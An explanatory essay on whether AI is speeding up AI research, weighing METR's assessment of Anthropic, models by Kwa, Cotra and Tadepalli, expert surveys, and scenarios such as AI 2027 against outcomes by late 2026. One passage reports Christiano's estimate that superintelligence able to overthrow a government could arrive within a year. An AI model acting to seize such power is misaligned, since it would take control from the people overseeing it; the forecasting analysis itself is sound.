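Anthropic reported producing about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as it used to, but its research did not become eight times as fast, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If coding takes half their time and the other work takes as long as before, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of two.

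But if research really needed fixed proportions of coding and other work, researchers would have little reason to write eight times as much code. A reader of a note by METR's Thomas Kwa points out that with half the work outside coding, useful code could only double. Either researchers are using code to replace some of their other work, for example by running a test where they would once have reasoned about the answer, or they are writing a lot of code that isn't worth much.

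Suppose they can replace some of it, and that research output is

(code)^½ × (other work)^½

Eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa's note for METR (2026) estimates in one version that researchers become 2.33 to 2.66 times as productive, assuming AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa says the true figure might be lower because AI may need twice as many lines as a person for the same job, much of the new code may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code, and researchers may write some of it because it's fun. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

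### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct estimate of AI's overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

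The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

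Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the speed of progress before or after it, but that the internal models make this interpretation much harder to defend.

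Anthropic's public and private statements also differed in emphasis. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unpublished version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

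Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress in effective compute comes from both more chips and better software. If the two contribute equally and chips keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software already contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra rounds these figures to a range of 2 to 3.

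Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or by a factor of 4 to 9. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra's best guess is a factor of about 10. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, but the agreement is weak evidence because people are bad at estimating such gains and the calculation has several uncertain steps.

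| What somebody measured or estimated | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Time that 16 developers took over their own tasks, 2025 | 19 percent longer |
| Anthropic's code output, second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as much |
| Anthropic researchers' productivity, one version of Kwa's model | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| Labour needed to double Anthropic's overall progress, Cotra | Roughly 10 times |
| Anthropic's overall progress on well-specified tasks, METR | About 2 times, not all due to AI |

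### Other explanations for the speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply caught up with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up once, with roughly steady progress before and after. Nobody thought that AI programmers caused OpenAI's speed-up, because AI wasn't yet good enough at programming. Perhaps both companies benefited from the same training method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic adopted it later.

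This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. It also fits Epoch's pair of straight lines. METR suggests other reasons for the lower figure, for instance that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. A second speed-up at OpenAI or a steadily steeper trend at Anthropic would count against nostalgebraist's account. METR may have seen better evidence on this point that is not public.

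Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has sped up the researchers but gives it less of the credit. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If software is improving three times as fast as before and labour is the only cause, labour must have risen about 7.4-fold. A 4.2-fold rise is enough if research compute is also double what it would have been on the old trend. With a realistic increase in research compute, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's confident statement about training compute doesn't settle how much research compute contributed, because experiments use chips too.

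If nostalgebraist's objection is right, Anthropic's speed-up may be over, and we can learn little from it about AI improving itself. If Tadepalli's is right, the feedback loop has started, but its speed depends on how many chips a company can keep adding.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics may have changed faster in 2026 than any other field. In the spring, Byrnes could still cite mathematicians who had seen language models produce no useful new concepts. By the end of November, AI had solved the cycle double cover conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem, and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

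Test scores had provided some warning, since the mathematics score in Epoch's April report was already rising faster than before. That score combines school competition problems with FrontierMath and other tests. Somebody who extended the trend could have predicted that AI would soon solve most of the test problems. But those problems have known answers, and the graph didn't show what score would mean a model could solve a famous unsolved problem.

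The formula behind the score shows how steady improvement can produce a sudden change. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take *a* = 1. A model eight units below a problem's difficulty has a 0.03 percent chance of solving it, and a model four units below has a 1.8 percent chance. Both look hopeless in a single attempt. But if a hundred agents try independently and a proof checker can recognise success, their chances of at least one solution are about 3 and 84 percent. An ordinary improvement in the model, combined with many attempts, takes the problem from almost certainly out of reach to probably solved.

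Forecasters could therefore foresee the direction of progress, but mostly not the dates. Nobody can measure *b* for a problem that has never been solved, and attempts by copies of one model are less independent than the calculation assumes. Mathematics was also an especially favourable field, because developers can train a model on endless problems whose answers a computer can check. Progress in mathematics is a good guide to what might happen in similar fields, such as parts of programming and chip design, but a poor one for management or law.

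### Work that a computer can't mark

All the measures that show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Tasks with answers that are easy to check suit both benchmarks and reinforcement learning, so benchmarks tend to measure what developers find easiest to improve.

The difference is visible even within programming. When METR (2025) gave an agent some of the tasks from its developer trial, the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Reviewers also care whether other people can understand and maintain the code.

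*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the two companies. Estimates of METR's 80 percent horizon, extrapolated from the models' scores on the Epoch index, were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the longer horizons are estimates. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly three years at the pace METR first reported, and a forecaster who reads METR's graph as a measure of ordinary office work could be wrong by that much.

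### Before and after full automation

Better measurements would still not cover the period that matters most for takeoff, after AI takes over all of the research. While people do part of the work, they can make up for AI's weaknesses but can also slow it down, and both effects will change once AI does all of it. A smooth trend up to that point could be followed by an explosion in progress or a slowdown.

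Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: from better AI to more research labour, from more labour to more research, and from more research to better AI. The first link looks much stronger to him than before. On the second, a twofold speed-up without a matching rise in compute is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would stop AI labour from helping much at all, although Tadepalli would dispute how much of the speed-up came from labour. A shortage could still slow progress later. The third link seems only a little stronger to him.

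Cotra notes that if the present acceleration compounds, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks it may or may not compound. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

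## What experts and detailed scenarios have predicted

Forecasts of what happens after AI takes over AI research depend heavily on judgement, because nobody can measure that period yet. Some forecasters have given their predictions in interviews and surveys, and others have written detailed scenarios. By December 2026, enough of the predicted dates had passed to show where the forecasters tend to go wrong.

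### Seventeen experts on the first human-level AI

In 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about what the first human-level AI would look like, meaning a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a person. Seven expected something close to the language models of the time, with changes to the design, better reinforcement learning, and a scaffold that let the model make and carry out plans. Four expected something quite different, and McLean put the other six in neither group.

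The majority relied mostly on the field's track record. Adrià Garriga-Alonso pointed out that deep learning (training large neural networks) had produced all the breakthroughs since 2010, and he saw no reason for that to change. Two of the seven added that researchers should concentrate on language models even if another design was more likely, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. That is a sensible way to choose a research topic, but it isn't evidence of what the first AGI will look like.

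The dissenters had more specific arguments. Adam Gleave thought developers might run out of training data before their systems reached human level, and would then need a system that learns more efficiently. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected the first general intelligence to resemble AlphaGo, and suspected that people were making the same mistake with language models. Ryan Greenblatt noted that language models reason mostly in words, while people also use intuitions and mental images. David Krueger came closest to forecasting a network. He described many neural networks that communicate with each other and sometimes operate as one. Such designs often fail because a researcher has to adjust them constantly, but Krueger expected AI to take over that work.

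The majority's predictions have been more accurate so far. The leading systems of 2026 are language models with reinforcement learning and scaffolds, and developers got around much of the data shortage by training on tasks that a computer can check. The large projects of 2026 used copies of one general model rather than a mixture of networks like the one Krueger described. Filan could still be right if language models stall before they can do everything people can.

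Filan also used a thought experiment about copies to argue that even if Google could hire an unlimited number of graduates, it couldn't automate itself, because it would soon run out of people to supervise them. The Bun translation, in which one engineer supervised dozens of agents, suggests that supervision is less of a limit than this argument implies, though most of Google's work lacks anything comparable to Bun's automatic tests.

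Richard Ngo, who argued in 2019 that AI services would merge into one agent, made the most successful prediction about jaggedness. He expected AI to be extremely good at short tasks long before it could do long ones. By the time a system could work alone for a month, he thought, it would already have published theoretical physics papers. In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in under four days, while people still had to manage most longer projects.

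Four of McLean's experts thought a very fast takeoff was likely, and one thought it unlikely. Krueger found it plausible that the world could go from fairly normal to overrun by superhuman AI in less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Only two experts discussed whether a single AI would end up in control, and both thought that more likely than a world with many AIs in control.

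These numbers are very small, and McLean warns against treating the interviews as a scientific survey. Everyone interviewed also worked on AI safety, a field that probably attracts people who already expect AI to become very powerful. The reasons the interviewees gave are more useful than the number who held each view.

### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047.

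AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked three further questions about what would happen next, and each respondent answered one of them. The first presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29 percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely.

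The other two questions assumed that high-level machine intelligence already existed. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. The median chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

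These answers are hard to apply to the first AGI because a machine counts as high-level machine intelligence only once it beats people at every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house. AI could be better than any human researcher for years before then. Much of an intelligence explosion might already be over before the two-year period began, and a respondent who expected that could still give a low number.

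The wording of the questions also changed the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, the date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. When they named a probability and asked for a year, the researchers put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. When they named years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away. Turning each person's three answers into a curve, and then averaging the curves, takes further judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

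Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to do so as the average. A more serious weakness is that knowing how to do AI research doesn't make somebody good at forecasting it. The researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 22, and solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems in 27. In fact, mathematics came first by a wide margin. Asked which occupations would be among the last that machines could take over, the researchers most often named ones in computing and mathematics.

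### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel repeatedly so that it can check earlier answers and see how views change. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a round of questions from April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

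The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports often leave out the condition, but it changes the forecast. A person with exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent

The same person would not reach an even chance until the late 2050s. These dates also depend on whichever occupation AI takes longest to master. If AI could do the work of every scientist and programmer by 2030 but could not match the best therapists or judges until 2050, the correct answer would still be 2050.

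The question also asked panellists to predict what the panel would say. In an earlier round, the institute presented predictions of how panellists would vote as if they were ordinary probabilities. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The difference matters because a forecaster could expect a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" while being sure that most would not.

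Median forecasts also don't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress on several questions that now have answers. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened in 2026.

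Benjamin Todd, who has sat on the panel since 2025, compares many forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd was wrong too, when he gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

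Many of these errors probably have one cause, so they don't show that experts always underestimate AI. AI began improving faster in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether that would last, so many chose figures between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, they were wrong about several benchmarks at once. They did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. This record is a good reason to expect faster progress than the panel does on tasks that a computer can check, but a much weaker reason to change the panel's date for AGI.

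### Patel and Erdil

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel was still explaining what AI lacked, but in November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

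Patel's argument starts from mathematics. He accepts critics' point that AI can prove theorems but hasn't invented important new fields, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Mathematicians also want understanding, so solved problems give them only part of what they want, but an AI company mainly wants to know which method trains a better model. Patel also thinks AI has advanced largely through persistence and combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which the researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier.

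The comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to checking results, because experiments on AI models are slower and less conclusive than running a proof checker. Patel has better support from Anthropic, which reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

Patel still thinks it matters that AI can't learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he again rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He now predicts that AI will first become an excellent AI researcher, and that its research will then produce a system that can do everything else. If he is right, the substitute worker that Aschenbrenner predicted would arrive after AI research is automated, and as a result of it.

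Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the second stage. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years AI would improve its own software enormously using a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

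Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a feedback loop. This fits his earlier work with Besiroglu and Ho on computer chess, where the central estimate of *r* was below 1. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which also needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance. They expected very intelligent AI to be one of many causes of faster growth. On this view, an AGI's full effect on growth would be delayed until the rest of the economy changed too.

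Patel was surprised by how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on. In terms of odds, 50 percent is four times as high as 20 percent and nine times as high as 10 percent, so fairly modest evidence could move one of them to the other's position. Some of that evidence should come soon. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated during 2027. Erdil predicts that in the same year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that do simple jobs like folding laundry at roughly human speed.

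Even Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now thinks a takeoff could be close. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development.

| Who | When | Milestone | Expected date |
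|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

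Some of the spread in these dates reflects different milestones rather than disagreement about AI. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which did much to change Patel's mind.

### Three pictures of the arrival

Unlike a survey that asks only for a date, a written scenario has to describe what arrives. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagine a leading company called OpenBrain, which builds a general model that is especially good at AI research. Many copies of the model then work on its successors, and during 2027 AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The first AGI in this story is a workforce of copies inside one company, and most of the takeoff happens before the wider economy has time to change. They wrote the story one period at a time, using trends, war games and expert comments, then discarded the first version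 and started over.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a similar system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of copies of one model would each be better than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and could work separately or together on tasks lasting days or weeks. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The essay differs from *AI 2027* mainly in predicting slower progress. Amodei expected experiments, scarce data and human institutions to slow the system down, so that it might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years rather than a few months.

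Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AGI will have a distinct arrival. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. A technology affects the economy only after people have built useful products from it and changed how they work. Cotra and Narayanan discuss one reason for delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A travel-booking agent or a self-driving car has to learn from failures in real conditions, and people may not want it to practise on them.

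That argument is strong for cars but much weaker for AI research, because a company can test a new training method on its own computers without anyone's permission. Narayanan seems to accept this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk from July, he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. But the other two scenarios are about that kind of discontinuity.

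### How *AI 2027* has done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the story. It puts the pace at about 65 percent for predictions with numbers. The story's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. At 65 percent of the pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the pace estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by August.

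| Prediction in *AI 2027* | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coding agents work more like employees than assistants in 2025 | Came true |
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | Came true |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Failed; the authors estimated zero to two months |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | Roughly right; about four months on the Epoch index |
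| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | Failed, as far as the authors know |
| The leader can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Probably failed |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Too low; Anthropic earned around $65 billion |
| Copies of one model take over AI research | Partly true |
| AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 | Undecided |

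AI 2027 has predicted the kind of system that would appear fairly well, and the world around it less well. Its most important error for the form of AGI was to overestimate the leading company's advantage. If the top companies are within two months of each other, several firms made up of AI copies could appear at nearly the same time, and none would have the long private lead that the fictional company OpenBrain has in the scenario.

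Grading their own predictions gave Lifland and Kokotajlo many choices. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised February's figure from about 65 percent to 75 percent. They had a good reason not to, since seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, and they later wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure. An independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, publishes evidence for and against each prediction and separately labels those that nobody can test yet.

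It is also hard to project the later pace from the pace so far, because the first year of a scenario in which progress accelerates looks much like the first year of many slower ones. Being on track in 2026 shows that the forecasters understood coding agents, but it is much weaker evidence that a feedback loop will take AI to superintelligence within a year of automating coding.

These forecasters have moved their dates a long way in both directions. When they published, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later. During 2025, they pushed their dates back. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire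 human research staff would probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. Either the speed-up was a large surprise or the new estimate is too high. The bottom of METR's plausible range implies a factor of only about 1.2. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was mainly catching up with OpenAI, the true figure could be small.

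They support the new date with several calculations, most of which point to some time in 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the calculations use data from Anthropic, and one of them gives mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo had similarly taken some extra confidence from three methods that gave him almost the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors admitted in the August update that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

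### How the rival pictures have done

Amodei was right about the form of the most impressive system of 2026, the group of identical agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although they belonged to OpenAI rather than Anthropic. Nobody has shown that any model is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. The date can't be scored, because Amodei said only that such a system *could* come as early as 2026, or much later. His prediction about biology is also undecided, because it applies only once the "country of geniuses" exists.

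*AI as Normal Technology* has predicted economic effects well. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nathan Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* In November the historian of technology Lee Vinsel described adoption of AI as thoroughly ordinary, even boring (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Narayanan's claim that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work has also held up, including during a month when company leaders said AGI had arrived.

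But this is only weak evidence against *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* also predicted that early agents would have trouble attracting users, and it put most of the upheaval in 2027 or later. If two theories both give an 80 percent chance of an ordinary-looking 2026, seeing one doesn't change their relative odds.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also hard to score because they don't put a number on "normal". Electricity took decades to change factories, while people took up the web much faster. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most panellists had expected 4 percent, and that the leading companies' revenue also passed most forecasts. A reader could call this slow, since AI played no part in over 94 percent of tasks, or fast, since adoption beat expectations. The exception for recursive self-improvement makes scoring harder still, because a sudden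 takeoff caused by AI research would not refute the framework. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard to identify a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. For the period up to full automation, though, the two views have so far been compatible.

To test the two views against each other, each side could forecast how much AI will change something measurable within a fixed time after a company automates its research. A supporter of the normal-technology view might predict that two years later, most occupations would still employ nearly as many people as before. Kokotajlo would presumably disagree, unless governments had stepped in.

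### Why a vivid scenario can seem too likely

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than its rivals because its authors chose to be concrete. The same detail can make the story seem more probable than it is. Each added event makes a story less likely, since all the earlier events still have to happen too. If a scenario has ten important steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of

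0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent

Yet each step looks likely when read on its own. In an experiment in the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break in relations would follow. The second group gave a higher probability on average, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a cause for the break, which made the story easier to imagine.

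A scenario about AGI moves from coding agents to automated research to superintelligence, and each step makes the next seem natural. Readers who follow it have not put the same effort into imagining a chip shortage, a long dispute over regulation, or a training method that stops working. Together, these alternatives may be more likely than the scenario, even if each is less likely on its own.

The most likely year can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but AGI has a 70 percent chance of not arriving by the end of that year, and the median is 2029. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to explain the difference.

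The general claim behind a story can still be probable even if the story itself is not. AI could automate its own research without China merging its laboratories or any company having a nine-month lead, so an intelligence explosion is more likely than this particular one. Detailed stories can also keep readers from underestimating the chance of events they haven't imagined. Most experts thought that AI was decades away from solving a famous mathematical problem, perhaps partly because they had never pictured how it might happen. Readers can keep this benefit by judging each claim in a story separately, including the chance that it comes true in a way the story doesn't describe.
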